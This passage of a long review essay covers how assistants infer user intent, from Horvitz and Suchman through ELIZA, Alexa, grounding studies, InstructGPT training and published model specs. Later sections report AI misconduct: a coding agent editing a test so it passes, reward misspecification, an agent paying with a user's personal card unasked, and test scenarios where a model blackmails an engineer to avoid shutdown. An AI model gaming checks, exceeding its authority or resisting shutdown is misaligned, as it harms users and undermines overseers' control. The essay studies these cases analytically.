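The rule also shows why Shneiderman's reversible actions matter to an agent. If an undo button raises the value of an unwanted action from 0 to 0.5, all three options have the same expected value when p is one third. The program should then wait below that point and act above it, and has no reason to ask. By contrast, if a wrong action is irreversible and worth −9, the program should not act without asking unless p is above about 0.98. (A designer could rescale all the values to run from 0 to 1, as Horvitz does, without changing the thresholds.) An agent told to delete all the old drafts is in this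 position when it reaches a file that might be the only copy of a chapter.

Several of Horvitz's twelve principles aim to reduce the harm from wrong guesses. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. If the user did not answer a question, it apologised and withdrew. It also learned when to offer help. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before they were ready for help with scheduling, so LookOut delayed its offers to match. The paper gives evidence that a program can apply the rule, but it reports no test of whether people with LookOut got more done, or minded the interruptions less, than people without it.

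### The list of goals and the estimate

Suchman's criticism of the copier's program suggests an objection to the rule. Horvitz's method improves on that program because it considers several possible goals and can allow for none of them being certain. But somebody still has to list those goals, and the program still has to estimate their probabilities from the little it can detect.

The estimate can be wrong. A program that cannot detect the ringing telephone will keep calculating 43% when the right figure is 27%, so with the values in the table, it will ask when it should wait. Its arithmetic is correct, but its starting figures no longer apply. The list causes a different problem. LookOut divided users into those who wanted to see the calendar or schedule something and those who did not. Someone who opens a message about lunch to find out who else is going falls into the second group, and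 LookOut has nothing to offer them.

Suchman's thesis raises a harder problem. She observes that speakers often settle what they mean only after hearing the reply: "our own intentions are clarified for us by the response of the other." If so, the user may not yet have a definite goal whose probability p could represent.

A defender of the rule can reply that this is why the program has the option of asking. A question lets the user correct the program before it acts, so it is a form of the repair that Suchman thinks conversation depends on. Suchman (2021), in *Talk with Machines, Redux*, a talk she gave in 1986, quotes a similar point from Joseph Weizenbaum about his program ELIZA. He wrote that ELIZA had mostly worked by concealing its lack of understanding, and that it would have to reveal its misunderstandings instead if people were to supply the information it needed. Horvitz and colleagues,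 the Lumière researchers, also note that "we can simply ask users about their goals and needs" instead of inferring them, although their Excel prototype did not ask them.

This reply answers part of the objection, because asking helps when the program's own calculation shows that it is unsure. A program that gives a probability of 0.95 to the wrong goal will act without asking, just as the copier kept showing its users the same instruction with no sign of doubt. In conversation, the person who has been misunderstood can also start the repair. LookOut partly allowed this, because users could edit the appointment, send the assistant away or call it up themselves. But when it asked a question, it listened for forms of yes and no, so a user could reject its guess but not explain what they wanted instead.

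### Questions from a language model

A language model can ask about whatever seems unclear without needing a list of goals, and the user can reply in any words. Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, give the example of someone in New York who asks an agent for an "affordable and convenient" flight to the Washington area. The agent asks whether a daytime flight from LaGuardia under $400 would suit. The user answers that Kennedy airport is fine too if it saves at least $100. The request did not include this condition, and the user may not have thought of it until the agent proposed an airport. Suchman had this kind of exchange in mind, and a question that allowed only yes or no would have cut it short.

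Their second example is harder for Horvitz's rule. A user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The agent finds a suitable flight, but the company's payment account has expired, so it pays with the user's personal card, which is saved on the website. It then reports only that the flight is booked. The agent was right about the goal, and p, the probability that the user wanted this flight, might have been close to 1. Long and Chilton argue that the agent went wrong by treating permission to book as permission to choose how to pay. In their view, whether an agent acts, asks, defers or pauses should depend on what the user has authorised as well as on how uncertain the task is.

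A designer could fit this case into the rule by treating payment as a separate action and assigning a very low value to charging the card without permission. That works if the designer has thought of payment beforehand, or if the agent can recognise that it has reached a new decision. Even then, predicting that a user would agree is different from getting their agreement, and a user who would gladly have lent the card may still object to finding the charge on a statement.

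Programming mistakes vary just as much in seriousness. A coding agent that has to export customer records in an unspecified format can pick one, mention the choice and easily change it later. If it has to delete "inactive" customers and nobody has defined the word, it should ask first, even if its own definition is plausible.

Long and Chilton cite research on agents that pause when a request is ambiguous, including Morae, a system presented by Yi-Hao Peng and colleagues in 2025 that pauses an agent operating a user interface so that the user can make a choice. They see such pauses as a way to keep the user in control while still automating the work. But pausing only for ambiguity would not have stopped the agent in the payment example, because it knew what the user wanted and had found a card that worked. It needed to recognize that the choice of card belonged to the user. Long and Chilton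 argue from invented cases and report no experiment, so their paper identifies choices that an agent should hand back but does not show how often agents fail to do so.

Long and Chilton also find a problem in the learning that Maes hoped for. A user whose company account is unavailable might say, "Use my personal card this time". If the agent proposes the same card on later trips and the user accepts out of convenience, the one-time exception becomes a habit, and the user keeps lending the company money. An agent that learns only from what people accept would treat each booking as evidence that they prefer to pay this way. They suggest that the agent should ask whether to switch back once the company account works again.

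## Recorded talk with voice assistants and chatbots

Unlike the copier's users, people using a chatbot can tell it what has gone wrong, ask what an instruction means, and often send a photograph. A machine that takes in this much might share enough of its user's situation to avoid the copier's problem. Researchers have studied such exchanges for nearly sixty years, first on paper printouts and later in recordings and chat logs.

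### Garfinkel at the terminal

Harold Garfinkel, whose random-answer counselling session Suchman compared with ELIZA, later worked with ELIZA himself. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs this little-known research from his archive. In 1967 and 1968, Garfinkel discussed the program at Harvard with collaborators of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum. At the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1969, he and his student William Korn wrote scripts for LYRIC, a similar program built to teach physics and mathematics. The archive holds records of 15 trial runs. The runs probably stopped because a grant application failed.

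These programs appealed to Garfinkel because a researcher could read the rules behind every reply, while the user could not. He told a meeting in 1968 that ELIZA supplied "one half" of each exchange, and that nobody could understand what it was doing until "the other violinist" joined in. Weizenbaum thought users who found ELIZA insightful were deluded, but on Garfinkel's view they were making sense of its replies as people do in any conversation. Eisenmann and colleagues add that users had to work harder because ELIZA contributed too little, and that this effort made the conversation more satisfying.

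Garfinkel tried to find out what the user contributes by disrupting the conversation. In one run with LYRIC he typed little except "Uh", "Well" and rows of dots, like someone who needs time to think. The program replied, "I understand perfectly. Tell me more." When he typed that he was thinking about what to say, it asked what he thought about it. The run ended with "My opinion isn't important" and then "Machine down". One of Korn's scripts answered "Your what?" to any sentence containing "my", including one that mentioned problems with "my mother".

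Garfinkel and Korn did the typing in these trials, so the runs do not show how other users would have coped, but they do show how much a cooperative user had been covering up. LYRIC could fill every turn with a plausible sentence without detecting that the other party had not yet said anything. In a note on one run, Garfinkel distinguished the finished printout, a "docile text", from the conversation as the person typing first experiences it. A reader of the printout can see how a puzzling reply turned out, but the person typing has to decide what to do about it straight away. Researchers who classify today's chat logs are likewise reading finished conversations that users had to work through turn by turn.

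### A quiz at the dinner table

For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018), Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues put an Amazon Echo, a loudspeaker with the voice assistant Alexa, in five homes for a month. Beside it they placed their own recorder, which always held the last minute of sound in memory. When somebody said "Alexa", the recorder saved that minute and recorded the next one, so the researchers could hear what people had been doing before they spoke to the device. They collected more than six hours of talk, including 883 requests.

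Their transcripts come from one family, the Kents, who had owned the device for about a week. At dinner on Mother's Day, Susan wants to play Beat the Intro, a game of guessing songs from their first few seconds. Her son Liam objects, his father Carl reminds him what day it is, and Susan tells Liam to keep eating his "orange stuff". In the middle of this, she asks Alexa for the game. The device acts only on the words that follow its name, so the meal and the occasion don't affect what it does. Carl tries next and gets five seconds of silence, and their daughter Emma concludes that Alexa, whom she calls "she", did not like that. Emma puts "play" in front of the game's name, and Alexa asks whether she wants to hear a station for "b b intro".

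Later Susan says, "Set us a family quiz." Alexa replies that it can't find the answer to the question it heard, though Susan gave a command. Emma leaves out "us" and Liam adds "please". Carl drops "set", then tries "enable family quiz". Alexa asks whether he wants to enable Neil Family Quiz, and Susan shouts, "Yes!" Porcheron and colleagues think the device probably did not recognise "set" as a command. None of its replies identified that word as the problem, so the family had to find the solution by trying variations.

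The Kents also helped the device in ways it could not detect. Their laughter died down when somebody said "Alexa", and Carl fitted his remarks into the short pause between the name and the request. The family also regulated who could use the device. When Emma started to ask for music that her parents might not enjoy, Susan told her to hold on a minute. Emma carried on and the music began. The device had received a clear request but could not tell whose turn it was.

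Porcheron and colleagues reject the term "conversational interface" for such devices. In conversation, a reply helps settle what the previous turn was, and a person who is told to do something can answer, "Are you asking me, or telling me?" When Alexa treated an instruction as a question, the Kents took it as a fault to work around. *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026) describes the use of language models as conversation, but it applies the word only to the sequence of turns and repairs and ascribes no understanding to the model. Whether or not the term fits, researchers can measure how much of the repair the machine does. The Kents did nearly all of it, but their 2018 device matched requests to a set of commands, whereas a language model can respond to a complaint in ordinary words.

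### How often language models check

Grounding is how people establish that they understand each other well enough for their present purpose, such as by asking what somebody meant, saying "I see", or asking a follow-up question that builds on what they have heard. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took written conversations in which an expert was teaching, supporting or persuading another person. They gave the language model GPT-3.5 each conversation up to one of the expert's messages and had it write that message. The model's versions were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked for clarification in about 3% of messages and the model never did.

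The researchers attribute part of this gap to preference training, which uses judgements about which of two responses is better. Somebody comparing two responses may well prefer the one that does the task straight away. But one of their own comparisons gave a mixed result. After preference training, the model Mistral asked follow-up questions in fewer messages (16% instead of 20%) but gave acknowledgements in more (19% instead of 12%).

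Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, including Eric Horvitz, who had led the Lumière project, studied real chatbot use in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025). They used a language model to label the turns in two large sets of chatbot logs and a third set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. Users clarified something in 6% of their turns and chatbots in 2%, which the researchers summarise by saying that models are three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. But the people who played assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the gap may come from the assistant's role as much as from the machine.

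The other differences are better evidence. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. Chatbots gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. A long answer can replace a question to the user by covering several things the user could have meant, but the user then has to find the relevant part. The rates at which users corrected and rephrased add up to 23% of their turns with chatbots, compared with 7% with human assistants. The tasks differed across the three sets, so none of these comparisons is exact.

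The same researchers built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests. They predicted how each user would probably continue, and scored models on whether they asked a suitable question or, if the request was already clear, simply answered. Seven models averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. The models nearly always answered clear requests directly, but took the initiative in only 2% of the cases that called for it. A small model reached 54% when a second program signaled when to ask. Some of the scoring is debatable. For example, the test counts a direct answer to "What causes tailbone pain?" as a failure, though the user might have wanted just a list of common causes. The models are also old by now; the newest is o3-mini, from early 2025.

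### Asking a model whether it is sure

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested how five models respond when the user starts the repair. They used about 5,100 arithmetic word problems, half of them unsolvable from the information given. After each answer they replied in one of three ways: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer quoted back, or "Shouldn't it be 36?", where 36 was never the right answer.

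| Model | Recognised an unsolvable problem at first | Kept a correct answer to a solvable problem | Corrected a wrong answer to an unsolvable problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 98% | 34–46%, but 13% after "Shouldn't it be 36?" |
| Phi-4 | 45% | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 63–92% | about 20–30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 18% | 57–69% | 45–52% |

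The ranges cover the different replies. GPT-4o hardly ever abandoned a correct answer, but it also tended to keep its wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected many more mistakes but abandoned a third or more of its correct answers. A user who asks either model "Are you sure?" therefore learns little from whether the answer changes, unless the user already knows how that model tends to respond.

In about 70% of the cases where Claude gave a wrong answer to an unsolvable problem, it mentioned the difficulty but answered anyway. A person who noticed that a number was missing would be more likely to ask for it. The set-up may partly explain this, because the researchers told every model to mark a final answer. They did not test people, so the study cannot show how far the models fall short of a human partner.

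Users also do less of this work with machines. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites recordings in twelve languages in which people started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. It also cites an experiment by Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie in which participants started repairs less often through a text interface, and less often still when they knew that a program had produced the words. Misunderstandings can then last longer than they would between two people, even if the program could have dealt with a complaint. According to *Mm, Wat?* (2025), conversational agents also struggle to tell when a user is signalling trouble with something the agent has said.

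Asking more questions would not necessarily help. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite research in which models asked vague questions that missed the difficulty, and asked more of them as the conversation went on, whereas people usually stop trying to repair a misunderstanding after one or two attempts. *Pardon?* (2026), a test for models that take in speech, removes the crucial words from a recording to see whether the model asks about them. It also removes unimportant stretches and counts a request for clarification there as a failure.

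### The four columns redrawn

Conversation requires more than checking and repairing. Schlangen (2023), in *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do*, argues that someone taking part in a face-to-face exchange needs to know the language and how the world generally works, and to keep track of the situation, what the speakers have said so far, and what the other person believes and wants. They also have to keep all this up to date while the other person is still speaking or acting, connect words with gestures and objects, and learn from the exchange. For example, "Put the poster up on the wall" doesn't mention drawing pins or tape, so the listener looks around to see which is available.

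A similar job shows how much of this a present-day assistant can get. Suppose two flatmates want to hang a mirror. Their assistant accepts text and images, keeps notes from earlier conversations and can search the web. Suchman's four columns might now look like this:

| What the assistant cannot detect | What reaches the model | What the flatmates can see | What the reply is based on |
|---|---|---|---|
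| They tap the wall and it sounds hollow. They want to cover a damp patch before the landlord visits on Friday | A photo of the mirror against the wall, and "How do I hang this here?" | Their own message and photo | The message and photo, a saved note that they rent, and the developer's standing instructions |
| They find some screws in a drawer | A shop's web page that gives the mirror's weight as 9 kg | A link to the page, and advice to use two screws with wall plugs | The weight, and what the model learned in training |
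| One of them remembers that the shower is on the other side of the wall | "Could there be a pipe there?" | Advice to check for pipes or choose another spot | The whole exchange so far |

The copier's program had only a form and a few switches to go on. This model has the flatmates' own words, a picture, the earlier turns and a note from another day. If they switched to speech and left the microphone on, it would also receive their remark about the hollow sound. Like the Echo, it would then have to work out which remarks were meant for it and whose wishes counted.

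The shower stays in the first column until someone thinks to mention it. Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, found enough of this kind of explaining and correcting in 1,193 chatbot conversations to give it its own categories. Besides requests for information or text, they list things users do to manage the exchange, such as describing their circumstances and giving feedback on a reply. A friend in the room would need less of this because they would have heard the wall and perhaps the shower.

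The damp patch is different, because a better camera would show the patch but not why the flatmates chose that spot for the mirror. A friend might not know either, but might ask. The answer would change the advice, since a mirror on a damp wall hides the problem and may well make it worse.

The last column has changed the most. For the copier, it held the designer's reasons, and a programmer could have identified the step that produced each instruction. Nobody wrote down a reason for the assistant to recommend wall plugs. The flatmates can follow the link to check the weight, but they may not see the developer's instructions or know that the saved note affected the answer. Some assistants display their reasoning as text, which can reveal a mistaken assumption, such as that the wall is solid brick, in time for the user to correct it. But this text, like an agent's task list, does not necessarily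 describe how the neural network arrived at its answer.

Users have always had to learn what a machine responds to. Grand Text Auto (2008) discusses interviews in which the sociologist Sherry Turkle found that some of ELIZA's users worked to keep up the illusion of a conversation, while others tried to get as much nonsense from it as possible. Both groups had to understand something about how the program worked. ELIZA's users could discover that it picked out keywords, and the copier's users could discover that it registered a couple of moving parts. Nobody can tell the flatmates so briefly which details in a photograph will affect the reply. The model receives far more from them than the copier did from its users, but it is harder for them to work out what it has missed.

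### Access and participation

The copier episodes give some support to the view that the asymmetry Suchman found was an engineering limit, and that engineers have now largely removed it. A photograph could have shown which part the users were pushing down, and the pair with a loose copy could have typed that they had one.

The opposing view is that having more data about a situation does not amount to taking part in it. For Schlangen, the participants in a conversation are independent, so either can act while the other is still speaking, and neither can make the other understand. They assume they are similar enough to see and interpret most things alike, and they repair the exchange when that assumption fails. In a typed chat, the model receives nothing until the user presses "send". People also have less reason to assume that the model is similar to them, since it may not pick out the same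 things in a photograph as a person would.

Studies of people working together also suggest that seeing the situation is of limited use by itself. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) review several in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*. In one, people repaired a bicycle better with a helper beside them than with one connected by audio and video, and the video added no significant benefit over sound alone. In others, a shared view of the work helped because partners could see that a step was complete without being told, but it helped their mutual understanding less when they saw the work from different angles. Poelitz and colleagues warn that a model can pick up its partner's expressions without sharing a plan. Their own test therefore has a person and GPT-4.1 solve a puzzle that they can finish only by coordinating their actions. The test reproduced some familiar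 patterns of human collaboration but also showed clear differences.

Suchman maintained in 2007 that her argument held "equally well" after twenty years and that her analysis applied to the latest conversational interfaces. She still described the differences in access as "radical asymmetries". She also thought that people would always have to make sense of an unfamiliar machine, however much its interface improved. That is still true of chatbots, but she was writing long before they ran on large language models, so her remarks don't show how much has changed since.

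By then Suchman had also become interested in when people treat something as a person or a machine, how they draw the line, and what follows from it, rather than in whether people and machines are alike. At the Kents' dinner, for example, Emma treated the silent loudspeaker as a "she" who had not liked the request, yet the family went on to try one command after another, as they might have tried keys in a lock. Suchman has continued to argue for the study of interaction. In 2023 she and many others co-wrote *Beyond Single-Mindedness*, which Schlangen cites as a wide-ranging case for it.

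Access has improved enormously, as the first view holds, but it was never the whole problem. The telephone instructors in Julie Burke's study couldn't see the pump and managed by adjusting to each reply. By that standard, the flatmates' assistant has plenty to work with, but it may not ask why they want the mirror there. The chat logs and the arithmetic problems suggest that models up to 2025 often would not have asked. But the small model did much better on RIFTS with only a prompt telling it when to ask, which is evidence against the idea that no amount of engineering could make a machine do more of this work.

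## Instruction-tuned assistants and what a user's request means

Whether an assistant asks about the damp patch or just recommends wall plugs depends a good deal on how its developer trained it. Most developers build on a method that OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They wanted GPT-3 to act on what users intended, including wishes that users rarely spell out, such as not being given invented facts.

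### Demonstrations, rankings and a reward model

OpenAI hired about 40 labellers on contract. They first wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses. For each of some 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers, a labeller then ranked between four and nine model responses from best to worst. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so this produced a lot of data for the effort.

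The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number, r. Training adjusts these numbers so that the difference between them predicts which response a labeller would choose:

probability that a labeller prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two responses have the same score, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%, and if A scores three points higher, it is 95%.

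In the last stage, the language model answered customers' prompts and the reward model scored each answer. A learning algorithm then made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, but penalized the language model for moving too far from the version trained on demonstrations. The penalty was included because a reward model only approximates what labellers like, and a language model trained hard enough to score well can learn to give answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

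Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. The figure was still 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it behave like an assistant. Labellers even preferred the responses of a much smaller InstructGPT model, less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, to GPT-3's. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

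Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two collections of standard academic tasks that other researchers had rewritten as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly 80% of the time. Ouyang's team thinks this is because academic tasks tend to have answers a computer can check, whereas more than half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas. Training on clear instructions had evidently not taught the models enough about what people wanted from looser ones.

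### Judging what a stranger meant

In its written instructions for the final evaluation, OpenAI told labellers that a helpful response follows the user's intention, which includes "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". The response should also ask for clarification if an instruction is too confusing, and avoid making up context. For example, a model asked for a polite reply to an email should not write that the user is busy this time but free next weekend, because the user never said so. But it can invent freely if asked to write an email to Socrates. In borderline cases, labellers were to choose the response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

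The labellers had not written the customers' prompts and could not ask the customers what they meant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller could misjudge what a user intended. Two labellers agreed on which response was better about 73% of the time. As with Garfinkel's clinic coders, some of that agreement may have come from shared assumptions.

The training also gave the model little practice at asking users what they meant. The researchers told labellers to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, the ones that most needed a question. In the last stage, each exchange ended after a single response, before the user could answer a question and get a better response. A clarifying question could therefore get a high score only if the reward model rated the question itself highly. This may partly explain why Shaikh and colleagues found chatbots so slow to ask.

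### Three ways to make the tests pass

Suppose a shop's website is meant to give free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and a programmer tells a coding agent to "make the tests pass". A test is a short program that runs part of the site and checks the result. One test places an order for exactly £50 and checks that there is no delivery charge. It fails because the code gives free delivery only on orders over £50, so the site adds £4.

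If the agent reads the request literally, it can change the test to expect a charge of £4. The tests then pass, as the programmer asked, but customers still pay for delivery they should get free. People usually defend literal readings as predictable, and they are when the words specify the action. A programmer who tells the agent to replace one symbol on line 40 keeps full control. But "make the tests pass" specifies only a result, as the shopping list does, so an agent that reads it literally may use any means to achieve it.

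On an intent-based reading, the agent assumes the programmer wants the site to charge correctly, and corrects the symbol. The programmer gets a useful result without explaining what tests are for, but has to rely on the agent's judgement about the purpose of the request.

An agent can also go too far in this direction. It might notice that the delivery code is untidy, infer that the programmer wants good code, and rewrite the whole module. The tests pass, and the new version may well be better. But the programmer now has several hundred lines to check instead of one symbol, and another part of the site may have depended on a quirk of the old version. It was also up to the programmer whether to spend an afternoon on a rewrite. Long and Chilton's travel agent made a similar mistake when it booked the right flight with the wrong card.

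The agent's change does not always show which reading of the request it used. If the shop raised its threshold last week, so that an order must now exceed £50, the code is right and the test is out of date. An agent that understood the request would then edit the test, because changing the code would give free delivery to orders that no longer qualify. To find out whether the code or the test is wrong, the agent has to check the shop's published terms or the record of recent changes, or ask somebody.

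### What a system could be aligned with

The philosopher Iason Gabriel listed several possible alignment targets in a 2020 paper, which Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, summarise. Gabriel was one of Kenton's co-authors. The right-hand column applies his list to the shop:

| Target | What the system should do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Get the tests to pass by any means |
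| Expressed intentions | What the person meant by the instruction | Make the site charge correctly |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Keep the change small, if the programmer has always rejected large ones |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly | Edit the test, if the shop has changed its rule and the programmer has not heard |
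| Interests or well-being | What is good for the person | Explain the fault and let the programmer correct it, if they are learning the job |
| Societal values | What is right by a society's standards | Consider the customers too, and object if the site hides the charge until they have paid |

The targets lower in the table can correct for a person's mistakes, but they require the system to know more and give it more room to overrule what the person said. An assistant that always acted on its view of someone's well-being would be hard to put up with. An assistant aligned only with the programmer would help the programmer cheat the customers. Gabriel concluded that societal values, or rather people's beliefs about them, might be the most suitable target.

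He also doubted that researchers could choose a target first and leave engineers to work out how to reach it, since each target needs different data. OpenAI faced this difficulty with InstructGPT. It wanted the model to follow users' intentions, but it could collect only labellers' judgements of those intentions.

Kenton and colleagues call this sort of gap misspecification, a difference between what designers intend and what they build. They describe it with a phrase from a 1975 management article, "rewarding A, while hoping for B". They were writing about systems that act only by producing text, but the idea applies directly to coding agents. Developers often reward these agents in training when the tests pass, because a computer can check that automatically. If nothing protects the tests, the agent gets the same reward for editing a test so that it passes as for correcting the code.

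An agent may alter a test even when it has not misunderstood the request. Kenton and colleagues distinguish an agent's trying to do what a person wants from its being competent to do it, though they note that nobody knows how to define "trying" mathematically for an AI system. An agent might understand exactly what the programmer meant and still edit the test, because training has made that its most likely action. Teaching it to interpret requests better would not help. Asking it what it was trying to do may not help either, since nobody could be sure its answer was correct.

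### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers now publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI introduced its Model Spec in May 2024 and announced a major revision in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). In the revision, OpenAI asks the assistant to consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its wording. If a request is unclear, the assistant can ask, or it can make its best guess and state its assumptions. When it is acting through tools and does not know what the user wants, it should be cautious about actions that would be hard to undo. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) adds that a model acting through tools has to fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

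Anthropic published the current version of *Claude's Constitution* on January 21, 2026. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want the model Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. In the shop example, one such standard is that a correction should be in the site's programming language. They also want Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions, which counts against the unrequested rewrite. If Claude meets an obstacle such as a failed test during a long task, they would much rather it reported that it could not see how to do the task than got round a safeguard, which rules out quietly altering the test.

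OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to read requests in much the same way, but they differ more in how they settle conflicts. OpenAI ranks every policy and instruction by authority in what it calls the chain of command, with its own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. When instructions conflict, the model should put "the letter and spirit" of the higher one first. Anthropic also distinguishes between itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Its *Claude new constitution* describes specific guidelines, on subjects such as medical advice, that take priority over general helpfulness but should never conflict with the constitution as a whole. Much of the rest depends on Claude's judgement. An earlier constitution relied more on explicit principles, according to Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026).

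Suppose the company that provides the coding agent has told it never to edit test files, and the programmer's test is out of date. The wording of the instruction forbids the edit, but its purpose is less certain. The company probably wanted to stop agents from faking success, and might not mind an edit that a programmer had approved, but it might also require a second person to check every change to a test. The agent can respect both the wording and the purpose by leaving the file alone and telling the programmer that the test seems to be wrong.

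In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that a system of rules like OpenAI's works well only if models follow the spirit of each rule, but expects trouble as models become more capable. Thezvi compares them to Isaac Asimov's robots, whose reasoning about the purpose of their laws shaped the whole future of his fictional universe. A model that is allowed to interpret a rule by its purpose can, if it is clever enough, find a purpose that justifies breaking the rule. Thezvi grants that language models are good at doing what people mean and that telling them to do so helps, but doubts that it removes this danger.

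Both documents are themselves instructions, and a model has to apply the phrase "neither too literally nor too liberally" to cases the writers never considered.

### Models that take prompts more literally

The move away from literal readings has sometimes reversed. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it warned developers in its prompting guide that the model followed instructions more closely and literally than its predecessors, which had inferred intent more freely. Early testers had noticed this, and OpenAI advised developers to be explicit. It presented the change as an advantage because one clear sentence was nearly always enough to correct unexpected behavior. Anthropic gave similar advice about its Claude 4 models a month later. Customers who missed the extra work that older models did unprompted might now have to ask for it.

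The change suits some people better than others. A developer who writes one prompt and runs it on thousands of documents has time to test it and add any missing instruction. A model that guesses what the prompt left out is a nuisance to that developer, because its guesses vary from one document to the next. Somebody who types a single line and wants an answer gains little from being able to specify everything. The programmer may or may not benefit, since a standing instruction not to touch the test files takes a minute to write but helps only if the programmer thinks of it beforehand.

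There is also a safety argument for following instructions. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, makes reliable instruction-following the first of four steps towards controlling what an advanced AI system is motivated to do. The step covers only "safe inputs", situations where any attempt by the system to go rogue would fail. If an AI follows instructions in these situations, people can observe and correct its behaviour. If it acts on its own theory of what they want, they first have to find out what that theory is. Carlsmith's later steps concern situations where going rogue is a real option, so he does not treat instruction-following as the whole of alignment.

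### Intentions that the exchange settles

All of this assumes that the user already has an intention to recover. Suchman, however, had argued that a speaker's intention often becomes definite only in light of the other person's reply. In the shop example, the programmer may have written the test in a hurry without considering whether an order of exactly £50 should qualify, and the shop's terms may say only "free delivery from around £50". If the agent asks, the programmer may have to settle the question with the manager, and until they do, there is no intention about this case to infer.

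An agent that corrects the symbol without telling the user has chosen the shop's delivery policy. Nobody is likely to object, because the tests pass and the change looks reasonable. A labeller comparing responses would probably mark the change as exactly what the user wanted.

Suchman's point has limits here. Before the exchange, the programmer already intended the site to charge customers correctly, which ruled out, among other things, editing a test to hide a fault. The exchange made that intention more specific. An agent can therefore still aim at the user's intent in much of what it does, but that intent doesn't settle every choice, and the agent needs to notice when it doesn't.

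A practical developer may answer that such cases are rare. Most people who ask for a sentence in Spanish or the capital of California know what they want, and an assistant that questioned them would be annoying. The InstructGPT data support this, since labellers marked the user's intent as unclear in only 7.9% of the test prompts. Many of the unclear requests do not need to be clarified in advance either. Someone who asks for a story about a bear at the beach can read a draft and then say that they wanted it funnier. The draft reveals what they want, as a question would, and a bad one wastes only a minute of their time.

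The figure probably understates the problem, however. It includes only requests that seemed unclear to a stranger, but people can also misunderstand an instruction that seems clear, as the copier's users did with "all of your originals". The prompts also came from people trying out a model on OpenAI's website, with little at stake. A coding agent makes many decisions during one request. If each independently had a 7.9% chance of being unclear, a task with ten decisions would have a 56% chance of containing at least one unclear decision. Some of those would be trivial, like the name of a file, but the rate at which single prompts are unclear is a poor guide to how often an agent should check with the user.

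### Examples and reasons

No developer can supply an example of every request, and a model trained only on examples may go wrong on new requests, as Wittgenstein's pupil did. Developers have therefore begun to test whether a model behaves better in unfamiliar situations if its training includes reasons for the right behaviour.

The most detailed experiments concern ethical dilemmas, not ambiguous requests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by doing something wrong. In one, the agent reads in company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such scenarios.

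The researchers first trained the assistant on about 10,000 examples of it behaving properly in very similar scenarios, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then produced new examples with an added instruction telling the assistant to think about its ethical obligations, and removed that instruction before training. In these examples, the assistant again did the right thing but explained why more fully. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind lowered it to about 1%.

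Another dataset did as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. In it, a user faced the dilemma and asked Claude for advice, so the model never practised refusing to do wrong itself. As a last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time. The model trained on the full dataset also did better on a broader assessment of Claude's conduct than models trained on near-copies of the test scenarios.

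The effects are large, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the explanations. The most successful additional instruction also told the assistant to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, so the new examples may have differed from the old ones in attitude as well as in explanation. The old examples also contained some reasoning. It is fair to conclude that the model learned more from thoughtful answers than from merely correct ones. The same could plausibly hold for interpreting requests, for example if training explained why a programmer wants tests, but these experiments did not try this.

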